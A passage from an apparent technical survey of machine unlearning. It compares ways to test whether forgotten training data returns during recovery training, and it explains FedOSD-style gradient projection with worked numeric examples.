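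**Membership inference.** Very different models can get similar scores on this attack. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) removed a random 30% of the training images from a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The model produced by a method called SCRUB had the same membership-inference score as the reference, 0.874, but it classified 64% of the forget images correctly, against 47% for the reference. All the methods they compared scored between 0.869 and 0.877, so a match on this test meant very little. A clear mismatch after recovery would still be worth investigating if the reference had the same further training.

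**Relearning speed.** A model that still holds traces of the forget data should relearn them quickly, even if it scores badly on them at first. To measure this, researchers train the unlearned model on the forget data themselves. This gives the data back to the model, so it has to be done on a copy that nobody will use. Tran and Woo propose a measure called relearning convergence delay, which adds up the model's remaining error over K steps of such training:

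delay = Σ (eₜ − e*), for t = 0 to K,

where eₜ is the error on the forget data after t steps and e* is the error of a model fully trained on them. A larger total means slower relearning.

The total delay depends on both how fast the model relearns and where it starts. If the excess error shrinks by a fixed fraction r at each step, the delay over a long run is the initial excess error divided by r. A model that starts at 0.9 and loses a tenth of its excess error per step has a delay of 9, and so does one that starts at 0.45 and loses a twentieth, even though it relearns half as fast. By the same arithmetic, damaging a model raises its delay. SalUn, one of the methods Tran and Woo compared, had a high delay but only 57% accuracy on the retained training images, compared with 93% for the reference.

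The training procedure also affects the measure. Tran and Woo tried three step sizes, and the methods mostly kept their order, but small steps made some scores difficult to tell apart. With a different optimiser, on an image generator that had unlearned nudity, adding noise to one unlearning method nearly halved its rate of nude images but made the model relearn slightly faster. A delay has little meaning unless it is compared with the reference, to see whether the unlearned model relearns faster under the same procedure. Aiming for the longest possible delay is a different goal from matching the reference.

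### When retraining is too expensive

For a developer without a retrained reference model, the most useful of several partial substitutes is a set of similar examples that the model never trained on. If the forget data and the unseen examples come from the same source, a model that never saw either should do about equally well on both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that recovery training raises accuracy from 10% to 40% on the forget data and from 22% to 28% on the unseen examples. The 12-point gap between 40% and 28% is the sign that the model still remembers some of the forget data. The rise from 10% to 28% isn't evidence of memory, because it only brings the forget data up to the level of data the model has never seen. When the forget data belongs to a departing client, such as a hospital, the unseen examples have to come from that client too, because another hospital's scans may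 be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to training.

A second substitute is a small-scale rehearsal. A developer can train a small model on part of the data, unlearn a sample, and then give the planned recovery training to both that model and a small reference retrained without that sample. This shows roughly how much a reference gains on this kind of data. It may also show whether a raw gain of ten points is alarming or ordinary, but it does not measure how much the full-size model leaks.

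The developer can also run recovery twice from the same unlearned model, with and without gradient projection. If projection prevents much of the gain on the forget data while retained accuracy recovers equally well, movement back toward w0 probably caused that part of the gain. The comparison requires one extra recovery run but no retraining from scratch. It cannot detect influence that returns without moving the model back toward w0.

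The classifier test that Dehghani and colleagues devised needs only the unlearned model and the name of the missing class, so it suits an outside auditor or a developer who has already deleted the original data and model. Its score is the harmonic mean of the gain in accuracy on the missing class and 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the others. Calculated from the average CIFAR-10 figures, the score is about 0.96 for DELETE and 0.49 for the reference. But the reference's score varies a great deal, reaching 0.86 for one class of CIFAR-100. Without a reference, a high score shows only that the class is easy to recover. The test is also less dependable when several classes have been removed at once.

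Chen and colleagues offer a score that needs no further training, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It is high when unlearning mostly changed weights whose inputs are active on the forget data but near zero on the retained data. They reason that recovery training can hardly move these weights, because the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is proportional to its input. Over the same 30 models, FRAG's rank correlation with the amount that returned was −0.78, a much stronger correlation than distance had.

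Most of FRAG's success comes from separating edits confined to a few weights from edits spread across the network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks spread-out edits only coarsely, and their averages for the smaller model suggest it may not rank them at all. Among four methods that train the whole network, RMU had the highest FRAG and the largest return of forgotten answers, while NPO had the lowest of both, which is the opposite of what the score should predict. Gradient ascent is one of these four, so FRAG is a poor guide for the usual sequence of gradient-based unlearning followed by recovery training.

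## How far the unlearning step should move the model

A small unlearning step does little damage to accuracy, but recovery training can easily move the weights back toward their original values. A large step is harder to reverse, but it does damage that takes more training to repair. Most methods take small steps because their objective contains an anchor term or something that works like one.

### How methods keep the model close

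Halimi and colleagues set a hard limit on distance, called a norm ball. The leaving client starts from the average of the other clients' latest models, w_ref, which it works out by taking its own latest model out of the shared average. It then takes gradient ascent steps on its own data. If a step ends further than δ from w_ref, the client moves the weights straight back until the distance is δ:

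w ← w_ref + δ(w − w_ref)/|w − w_ref|.

If w_ref = (1, 1) and the maximum distance δ is 2, a step that ends at (4, 5) is 5 away from w_ref, so the client pulls the model back to (2.2, 2.6). In the experiments, δ was a third of the average distance between w_ref and a random model.

The limit protects accuracy because w_ref works well for the remaining clients, and models near it should not be much worse. But the loss the client is raising has no maximum, so ascent tends to push the weights to the edge of the ball. The retained loss is high there, and a good model, w_ref, is only δ away. In Pan and colleagues' tests, most of the backdoor came back during recovery training.

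The centre of the ball, w_ref, also carries the influence that the client wants removed, because the other clients trained their latest models from the shared one. With ten clients of equal size, w_ref differs from the shared model by only a ninth of the gap between the shared model and the leaving client's latest model, so the ball is practically centred on w0.

A softer limit is to add a squared-distance penalty, (μ/2)|w − w0|², to the unlearning loss. The penalty pulls the weights back toward w0 with a force of μ times their distance from it. If unlearning pushes outward with a constant force of 2, the weights stop at distance 4 when μ = 0.5 and at distance 1 when μ = 2. But the penalty penalizes movement equally in all directions, including movement that removes the forget data's influence.

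Some methods therefore penalise changes to important weights more heavily. *Learning to Unlearn* (2023) uses such a penalty when removing individual images from a classifier. In a test on faces in three classes, plain gradient ascent made the classifier less accurate than guessing once it had unlearned more than four images. The regularised versions did better throughout, and weighting by importance helped most when removing few images. If the penalty protects the weights that retained predictions depend on, recovery training will also have less to repair.

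A method can keep the model close to w0 without a distance term. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual objective as a forgetting loss plus λ times the loss on the retained data, where a larger λ keeps the model closer to the original. Small learning rates and early stopping have the same effect. The paper is concerned with privacy, because anyone who holds both models can subtract one from the other. After gradient ascent, the difference is roughly the gradient of the forget data, from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct an example. Staying close to w0 can therefore expose the data even without recovery training.

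Other anchor terms compare outputs instead of weights. SCRUB penalises differences between the original and new models' predicted probabilities on retained data, while pushing the two apart on forget data. RMU and Circuit Breakers do something similar with activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. These penalties protect accuracy directly, and recovery would have nothing to repair if the match on retained data were exact, but a penalty only makes it approximate. The penalties also don't constrain the weights, and training in small steps from w0 usually ends at a solution near w0.

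A model can retain a forgotten ability in its weights even when its outputs almost perfectly match those of a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model that had imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Because this test used forget data, it is evidence of leftover knowledge but doesn't show what ordinary recovery training would restore.

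### Images that came back without retraining on them

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested ordinary recovery on image classifiers small enough to retrain. Their main model was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. For the forget data, they chose 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class, because the retrained reference scored almost perfectly on typical or randomly chosen ones, so the test could not separate good unlearning from bad.

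After unlearning, the researchers trained each model for ten epochs on retained photographs only. Accuracy on the forget photographs rose from around 50% to nearly 100% under SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and a method that assigns random labels to forget images. The retrained reference stayed at about 50% after the same training, so almost all of the rise was leakage. The result was similar when the forget data came from all ten classes. A simple membership-inference test would not have revealed the leakage under SCRUB, since it scored 51.6% there and 52.2% on the reference, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

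The models that reverted had moved least from their original weights. Models unlearned with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, had moved further and resisted reverting better. Linear mode connectivity results were consistent with this. The straight line between the weights of the original model and the SCRUB model crossed no barrier, but the line between the original and the retrained reference did.

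Siddiqui and colleagues then designed three methods to separate the models on purpose:

- **Weight Distortion** adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains on the retained data.
- **Weight Dist Reg** trains on the retained data while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- **CBFT** trains the model to do well on retained data while making the midpoint between it and the original do badly, which creates a barrier.

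Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and were the most resistant to recovery training on CIFAR-10. CBFT created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights less, and it was less resistant. The researchers concluded that distance predicted resistance more reliably than barrier size did. Weight Dist Reg and CBFT also helped as a second stage after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers, so a developer can add them to an existing unlearning procedure.

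The next table compares Weight Distortion to further training on retained data with weight decay. "Recovery" refers to the ten epochs of training on retained data after unlearning.

| Method | Unlearning epochs | Forget accuracy before recovery | Forget accuracy after recovery | Test accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
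| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 10 | 52.8% | 61.4% | 89.9% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

Weight Distortion works after a single epoch. This matters because 100 epochs of unlearning took about 2.5 hours, nearly as long as the 3 hours it took to train the original model. However, it lowers test accuracy by about three points, and its forget accuracy still ends roughly ten points above the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy.

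The advantage partly depends on tuning. Weight Dist Reg reverted when the researchers doubled the network's size without changing the settings. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, it had hardly unlearned before recovery, with 84.4% accuracy on the forget images against 67.5% for the reference. Recovery lowered its accuracy to 73.9% but raised SCRUB's from 85.7% to 93.4%. The reference ended at 63.5%.

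*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found something similar in language models, where REPO changed the weights more than the two alternatives and also resisted relearning better. But methods that move the model further also differ in other ways. Even Weight Distortion, which is meant to increase distance, does so by damaging the network, so its success could come from the damage and the retraining that follows rather than the distance.

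### Which weights move

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of weights matters more than the distance. Their score, FRAG, starts from two measures of a weight's importance. If W is the weight's original value, and x_f and x_r are the typical sizes of its input on forget and retained data, then

F = |W| · x_f / x_r and R = |W| · x_r / x_f.

F is high for weights that mainly serve the forget data, and R for those that mainly serve the retained data. Let D be the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights. Then

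FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular.

If two weights of size 1 have inputs of 4 and 1 on forget data and 1 and 4 on retained data, then F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.94, while changing both equally gives 0. Making either change a hundred times larger does not change the score. Scores in real networks are much lower because an edit never aligns this closely with F across millions of weights.

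Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP) is an unlearning method that uses the same measures to choose which weights to set to zero. Within each row of a layer's weight matrix, it scores each weight by taking its rank by F, subtracting a fraction of its rank by R, and adding a term that favours large weights. It then zeroes the few per cent with the highest scores, typically 3% of the weights in the feed-forward layers.

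The table shows extraction strength for the larger of two language models on the questions about invented authors, before and after one epoch of training on retained data only. Utility combines several measures of performance on other questions. Selective Pruning is an earlier method that removes whole neurons. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on forget data with ordinary training on retained data.

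| Method | Distance from w0 | Extraction before | Extraction after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.655 |
| GradDiff | 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.4 | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.671 |
| RMU | 1.5 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.664 |
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.665 |
| FRP | 162 | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.598 |
| Selective Pruning | 192 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.613 |

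Selective Pruning moved the model further than FRP, yet more of the forgotten answers returned. In a closer comparison on the smaller model, Chen and colleagues matched the two methods at distances of 120 and 123. After further training that included the forget data, extraction rose by 0.144 for Selective Pruning and by 0.049 for FRP, a difference that distance cannot explain. FRP had also reduced utility more, but that does not fully explain the difference either. When the researchers adjusted RMU and FRP to a similar utility of about 0.52, extraction rose by 0.28 to 0.49 for RMU and by only 0.09 to 0.16 for FRP.

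FRP compares less well in the table for ordinary recovery. NPO moved the weights about a hundredth as far as FRP did, ended with a lower extraction score and kept its utility. FRAG is also not clearly a better predictor than distance here. Calculated from the six methods' averages, the rank correlation with the rise in extraction is −0.54 for distance and −0.23 for FRAG. On the smaller model, both are −0.49. Six methods are too few to rank the two predictors, but FRAG's clear lead came from tests in which the further training included forget data, even though the theory behind it applies best when training uses retained data alone.

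FRP's resistance also has limits. After ten epochs of training on both kinds of data, its extraction score reached 0.752, against 0.999 for RMU and 0.365 for the retrained reference. Linear mode connectivity had been informative in image classifiers but was not in these language models. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in any of 42 models unlearned by FRP or by training the whole network, including models that reverted badly.

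### When distance means nothing

Random damage can move a model far from the original without any unlearning. Chen and colleagues added noise to a 14-billion-parameter language model until its distance from the original was 404, close to FRP's 443. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of questions on hazardous cybersecurity correctly, compared with 58.3% for the original. After training on retained data, its score fell by another 2.7 points. The model had forgotten almost nothing that recovery training could restore, but someone who looked only at the distance and the change during recovery would have called this robust unlearning.

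Weight Distortion also uses random noise, so noise can be useful. The noise moved ResNet-18 by about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66, enough to disrupt its memory of the photographs, and training on the retained data then restored its other abilities. A developer who uses noise should check that performance on the forget data has fallen to the reference's level before taking flat performance on that data during recovery training as a sign that unlearning worked.

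Distance can also grow without any change in the model's behaviour. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two common symmetries.

The first is permutation. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. The second is rescaling, which works for neurons that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose such a neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so that a positive input x contributes 6x. With weights of 30 and 0.2 it still contributes 6x, but the incoming weight has moved by 27.

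Permutation does not slow reverting. If P reorders the neurons, the loss is the same at Pw as at w, and the gradient at Pw is the gradient at w reordered by P. Each step of gradient descent from Pw is therefore a reordered copy of the step from w. The model moves toward a reordered copy of w0, so all the forgotten data can return while the weights stay far from w0. Rescaling does change the course of training, because it changes the relative size of the gradients, but it removes nothing from the model by itself.

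Connectivity has the same weakness. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the hypothesis that straight low-loss paths connect low-loss models once their neurons are in matching order. If so, a loss barrier between the original and unlearned models might only mean that their neurons are ordered differently.

Ordinary unlearning starts at w0 and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to reorder many neurons by accident. The risk is greater for a method that rewards distance directly, because rescaling can increase distance without reducing accuracy. Weight Dist Reg must have done more than rescale the weights on CIFAR-10, since it lowered forget accuracy and resisted recovery, but its distance alone would not prove this. Maheri and colleagues deliberately use such transformations so that an attacker can learn less from the difference between the two models.

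### Negating a layer

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a large step that takes almost no computation. The server multiplies the first layer's weights by −1 and sends the model to the remaining clients, who train it in ordinary rounds. The method needs no forget data and no record of past updates. The later layers receive features they were not trained on, so the loss jumps. The features are still useful, though, so repairing the model should be faster than training from random weights.

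Their argument for a large step rests on a limit to what recovery can change. Under smooth gradient descent, the distance that the weights travel in time t is at most

√(t × the fall in the retained loss).

At the original weights w0, the loss on the retained data is already low, so the model forgets slowly if training simply continues from there. If the unlearning step first raises this loss, later training can move the weights further. The room for the loss to fall limits how far the weights can move but does not determine their direction, so they could still move back towards w0.

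Negation blocks the straight path from the negated layer back to the original one, because the halfway point is a layer of zeros, through which no information about the image can pass. But recovery could restore the old function without returning to w0. Khalil and colleagues point out that negating both a convolution layer and the normalisation layer after it has no effect, because the two negations cancel. If the server negates only the convolution, training could in principle undo this by flipping the signs in the normalisation layer.

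The test of NoT used ten clients with similar data, one of which left. The table gives accuracy on the leaving client's data after recovery, and the aim is to match the reference. "No unlearning" means the remaining clients kept training the original model.

| Network and data | Reference | No unlearning | Norm ball | NoT | NoT's communication, as share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 83.9% | 53% |
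| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 53.3% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 55.2% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 91.6% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.0% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | 83% |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 48.3% | 94.2% | 61.4% | 50.8% | 46% |

NoT came closer to the reference than the norm ball in all five cases. It did best on the vision transformer, where forget accuracy came within three points of the reference with less than half the communication that retraining would have needed. It did poorly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where forget accuracy stayed 12 points above the reference and recovery used 83% of the communication needed for retraining. On the small network, even continued training without unlearning came within three points of the reference, so those results are a weak test.

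The type of change also mattered. On the vision transformer, Khalil and colleagues tried replacing the same layer with random weights or adding noise to it, and neither did much better than no unlearning. Random weights of similar size would have moved the layer about 70% as far as negation did, so the difference in distance seems unlikely to explain all of negation's advantage.

### Choosing a small or a large step

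A small unlearning step followed by recovery with gradient projection is the better choice when the model has to stay usable and the number of training rounds has to be kept low. The step should harm predictions on the retained data as little as possible, so that recovery can be short. Gradient projection blocks movement towards w0 during recovery. The developer has to store w0, which still contains the forget data, until recovery ends. NoT and Weight Distortion do not need a stored copy.

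A large step makes sense when retained data and computing time are plentiful and a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. Lee and colleagues offer a way to adjust its size in their method UNDO. They first unlearn in the usual way, then mix the resulting weights wᵤ with random noise N:

w = (1 − α)wᵤ + αβN.

α controls how much of the old model is discarded, and β controls the size of the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the unlearned model's outputs until it reaches 95% of that model's performance on retained data. Tran and Woo also mix in random weights, but they do so repeatedly during unlearning.

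In tests that removed Korean or multiplication and division from small language models, a higher α made the models more resistant to relearning but required more repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a retrained model's resistance with 60–80% of the computation. A light setting (α = 0.25) lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's score on a general-knowledge test by nearly five points. Lee and colleagues suspect they gave that model too little repair training.

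It therefore helps to estimate the length of recovery before choosing a step. If a large step would need 80% or more of the resources that retraining needs, as NoT did in two of its five tests, retraining is usually the better choice because it removes doubt about whether the model still holds forgotten data. If one epoch of Weight Distortion and a short recovery give acceptable accuracy, they use far fewer resources. A fair trial trains both candidates to the same retained accuracy before comparing their forget performance with the reference, since a model that has recovered less will often look as if it has forgotten more.

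Adding gradient projection to a large random step is unlikely to help much. The direction from w0 to the current weights is then mostly noise, so blocking movement back along it mainly stops recovery from removing that noise. The change from unlearning itself is much smaller and nearly perpendicular to that direction, so recovery could reverse it almost freely.

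## How to project recovery gradients, step by step

FedOSD, a method by Pan and colleagues, applies gradient projection during recovery training. The projection could also follow other unlearning steps, but FedOSD's unlearning stage is designed to do little damage to the model's performance for the remaining clients, so recovery training has less to repair.

### The unlearning stage

FedOSD replaces gradient ascent with ordinary descent on a different loss. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, the leaving client minimises

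−log(1 − p/2).

This loss falls from 0.69 at p = 1 to its minimum of 0 at p = 0, so lowering it pushes p towards zero. The objective used in gradient ascent has no such minimum.

The table shows where the 2 comes from. It lists the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the correct label's raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities.

| What the leaving client does | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
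|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on −log p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Descent on −log(1 − p) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Descent on −log(1 − p/2) | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

Under gradient ascent, the gradient keeps growing as the model forgets. Without the 2, it fades, but it starts about a hundred times stronger than the gradient from ordinary training on an equally familiar image. Because the original model is confident about most of its training images, the leaving client's gradient would outweigh the other clients' gradients in the first rounds. When Pan and colleagues left out the 2, retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.8%, about the same as random guessing.

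In every unlearning round, the leaving client sends its gradient g_u on the new loss, and each remaining client sends its gradient on the ordinary loss. The server then finds the direction closest to −g_u that is perpendicular to all the remaining clients' gradients, and scales it to the length of g_u. Suppose a model has three weights, the remaining clients' gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and g_u = (2, 1, 2). A direction perpendicular to both remaining gradients can change only the third weight, so −g_u loses its first two entries and becomes (0, 0, −2). Scaling this to the length of g_u, which is 3, gives (0, 0, −3).

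A small step perpendicular to all nine remaining clients' gradients leaves each client's loss unchanged, apart from the effect of curvature. Such directions are easy to find because nine gradients rule out at most nine dimensions out of thousands or millions. The calculation is also small, since it mainly requires a 9 × 9 table of dot products between the gradients.

Pan and colleagues tested an alternative on CIFAR-10: choosing a direction that lowers every client's loss, including the leaving client's unlearning loss. The backdoor still worked on 33% of marked images when unlearning ended. They attribute the failure to the model getting stuck early, at a point where no step can lower all the losses at once.

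*Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) similarly restricts gradient ascent to directions perpendicular to the remaining clients' gradients. It requires a single round of local training from each client, whereas FedOSD recomputes the gradients every round, for up to 100 rounds, and requires all the clients to take part.

The perpendicular step also weakens the pull back to w0. After the first such step, the anchor direction a = w − w0 is perpendicular to the gradients that the remaining clients had at w0. If g · a is now positive, the gradients must have changed since w0. These changes build up over many rounds, and the backdoor returned in Pan and colleagues' tests when they ran recovery without the projection.

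### The recovery algorithm

The developer saves a copy of w0 before unlearning starts. Once unlearning ends, the leaving client drops out and the others repeat the following round:

1. The server sends the current weights w to the remaining clients.
2. Each client i trains on its own data, ends at weights wᵢ, and computes gᵢ = (w − wᵢ)/η, where η is the learning rate.
3. The client computes the anchor direction, a = w − w0.
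4. It computes the dot product gᵢ · a, taken over all the weights of the network together. If the result is zero or negative, the client keeps gᵢ as it is and skips to step 7.
5. If the result is positive, the client projects its gradient onto the normal plane, the set of directions perpendicular to a: gᵢ′ = gᵢ − (gᵢ · a / |a|²) a.
6. It rescales gᵢ′ to the length that gᵢ had before the projection.
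7. It uploads the result, and the server takes the plain average ḡ′ over the remaining clients.
8. The server updates the model: w ← w − ηḡ′.

The sign in step 4 is easy to get wrong. The client projects when the dot product is positive, because a gradient that points away from w0 produces a step towards it.

In Pan and colleagues' paper, the rescaling in step 6 appears only in the pseudocode and in a proof in the appendix, so anyone who reimplements the method from the main description will miss it. Outside federated learning, the same procedure works with a single gradient, and the averaging in step 7 is unnecessary.

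It helps to record how many clients had a positive dot product in each round. If hardly any did, the projection changed few gradients and contributed little to a good final result.

### Why the distance cannot fall

With ḡ′ in place of g, the earlier formula for the squared distance after a step becomes

|new w − w0|² = |w − w0|² − 2η(ḡ′ · a) + η²|ḡ′|².

Each client's contribution to ḡ′ · a is zero if the client projected its gradient, and zero or negative if it did not. Rescaling multiplies a vector by a positive number, so it cannot make a contribution positive. The average ḡ′ · a is at most zero, so the middle term cannot reduce the distance, and the last term can only increase it. The argument still holds if the server weights clients by the amount of data they have.

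If every client projects its gradient, the step is perpendicular to a, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new squared distance is the old squared distance plus the squared length of the step. The model therefore drifts slightly outwards, and it drifts further with larger steps. This result doesn't require a small learning rate or a convex loss.

The guarantee covers only distance. How much of the forget data's influence stays out of the model depends on how forgetting varies among points at the same distance or farther away.

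### The two-direction example with projection

In the earlier example, the weights' displacement from w0 is (x, y), the retained loss is ½x², and forgetting is x + y. Unlearning left the model at (0.8, 0.6), so a = (0.8, 0.6) and |a|² = 1. The gradient of the retained loss is g = (0.8, 0), and g · a = 0.64. This is positive, so the client projects:

g′ = (0.8, 0) − 0.64 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.288, −0.384).

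As a check, g′ · a = 0.2304 − 0.2304 = 0. The projection shortened the gradient from 0.8 to 0.48, and rescaling it to 0.8 gives (0.48, −0.64).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and no rescaling, the model moves to (0.7712, 0.6384), and the retained loss falls from 0.320 to 0.297. It would fall to 0.283 with rescaling and to 0.259 with an ordinary step. The table compares projection without rescaling to ordinary recovery from the same starting point.

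| Recovery steps | Loss, ordinary | Loss, projected | Distance, ordinary | Distance, projected | Forgetting, ordinary | Forgetting, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.297 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 1.02 |

With very small steps, the projected model would move along the circle of radius 1 around w0 and stop at (0, 1), where forgetting is 1.0. Ordinary recovery ends with forgetting at 0.6. Both repair the retained loss completely, but projection reduces forgetting by 0.4 instead of 0.8 and takes more steps.

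In this example, forgetting still falls by more than a quarter even though the distance to w0 never shrinks. Minimizing the retained loss only requires x to be zero, but x also contributed to forgetting. Projection raises y as x falls, which only partly offsets the drop in forgetting.

### Projecting each client's gradient or the average

FedOSD projects each client's gradient before averaging. The server could instead average the raw gradients and project once. The two orders give different results when some clients' updates would move the model toward w0 and others would move it away.

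Suppose a = (1, 0) and two clients have the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). If we ignore rescaling, projecting each client's gradient separately changes the first to (0, 1) and leaves the second unchanged, so the average is (−0.5, 1). Averaging first gives (0.5, 1), which the projection changes to (0, 1). Both updates prevent a return to w0, but the per-client version also pushes the model away from w0, because it removes the first client's push towards w0 and keeps the second client's push away from it.

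That push can work against the repair. For example, gradients of (10, −1) and (−8, 3) average to (1, 1). Per-client projection changes them to (0, −1) and (−8, 3), which average to (−4, 1). The dot product of this update with the true average gradient is −4 + 1 = −3, so a small step along it raises the average loss on the retained data. Rescaling lowers the dot product further, to about −7.5. Projecting after averaging cannot produce a negative dot product, because removing one component from a vector leaves a remainder whose dot product with the original is zero or positive.

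Averaging first also requires fewer corrections, because the average gradient needs none if it doesn't point towards w0, even when some clients' gradients do. It looks like the better default for most purposes, although Pan and colleagues tested only the per-client version.

In FedCARE, Li and colleagues project on the server after averaging. The remaining clients freeze the layers that extract features from an image and retrain only the classifier head, the final part that turns features into labels. The server then removes any movement of the head along the line from the unlearned head to the original one. This direction stays fixed, whereas FedOSD recomputes its direction every round as the model moves.

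A fixed direction is stricter than a moving one. It keeps the model on the far side of a plane that passes through the unlearned weights, perpendicular to the line back to w0. Every point on that side is at least as far from w0 as the unlearned model was. The moving direction only keeps the model outside a sphere around w0, so the model can move around the sphere to places the plane would block. In the two-direction example, a fixed direction would take recovery to (0, 1.67), with forgetting of 1.67 instead of 1.0. That is more than the 1.4 it started with, and more forgetting is not necessarily better when the aim is to match a retrained reference.

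Li and colleagues also ran FedCARE without the frozen layers, keeping the server's projection. The backdoor then worked on 29.6% of marked images according to their table, or 36.6% according to their text, compared with 45.8% after ordinary recovery. They conclude that projection on the server is not enough alone. But they define their projection only for the classifier head, so the newly unfrozen layers were probably free to move back in this test. The test is therefore weak evidence about projecting the averaged gradient of the whole network.

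### What rescaling does

Projection shortens a gradient, and rescaling restores its length. The multiplier depends only on the cosine of the angle between g and a, which is 1 when they point the same way:

1 / √(1 − cos²).

| Cosine between g and a | Multiplier | Loss reduction without rescaling | Loss reduction with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 1.7 | 36% | 60% |
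| 0.99 | 7.1 | 2% | 14% |

The loss reductions assume a very small step and are given as a share of what the same step would achieve with the original gradient. When the cosine is high, recovery nearly stalls without rescaling, which is the main reason for step 6. Rescaling also keeps a client from losing influence on the average just because most of its gradient pointed back to w0.

Rescaling also enlarges any error left in the gradient after projection. A gradient computed from a small batch of images contains random error, and at a cosine of 0.99, much of what remains after projection may be error, which the client then multiplies by seven. Each step also adds its squared length to the squared distance from w0, so large multipliers speed up the outward drift.

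If the cosine between g and a is exactly 1, projection leaves nothing to rescale. For example, if unlearning had left the model in the two-direction example at (1.4, 0), g and a would be identical, g′ would be zero, and step 6 would divide zero by zero. Code therefore needs to check whether g′ is very short before rescaling it. Li and colleagues do not rescale, but they add a small constant to the projection's denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a is zero.

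A cautious implementation could cap the multiplier at about 2, which would keep the distance guarantee and change nothing for cosines below about 0.87. You can tell from the cosines whether the choice matters. In a network with millions of weights, a gradient may have only a small component along any one direction, and then the multiplier is close to 1.

### Local epochs and optimisers

Pan and colleagues have each client train for one epoch per round and treat (w − wᵢ)/η as the client's gradient. The formula actually gives the sum of the gradients from every training step. For example, a client with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and batches of 200 takes 25 steps per epoch, so the sum contains 25 gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. With several epochs, the sum approximates the gradient at w less accurately.

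The distance guarantee still holds when clients train for several local epochs, because the derivation works for any vector that the client projects. A client's private copy may move closer to w0 during training, but the shared model receives only the projected total. Pan and colleagues repeated their Fashion-MNIST test with five local epochs, and the ASR after recovery stayed below 4%.

Long local training makes the projected step less reliable as a repair. Suppose a client in the two-direction example trains until its loss is zero, moving from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6). Projecting the whole movement without rescaling takes the shared model to about (0.51, 0.98). The distance to w0 grows from 1 to 1.11 in one round, and the shared model's retained loss is still 0.131. Shorter local training with more frequent projection keeps the model closer to the sphere but requires more communication.

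The optimiser matters more in centralised training, where one might pass the projected gradient to Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step separately. This scaling can bring the model closer to w0 despite the projection. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With g′ = (0.288, −0.384) and a learning rate of 0.1, it would move the model from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.7), reducing its distance from w0 to 0.99.

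The remedy is to project the optimiser's complete step, including any momentum and weight decay, just before applying it. In federated learning, clients can use any optimiser because they project the total change in their weights after training. The server must still apply the average of these changes as a plain step, or project again.

### Storing w0 and running time

The w0 file is small, about 44 megabytes for ResNet-18 (11 million weights at four bytes each), but it contains the model from before unlearning, which someone asked to have changed.

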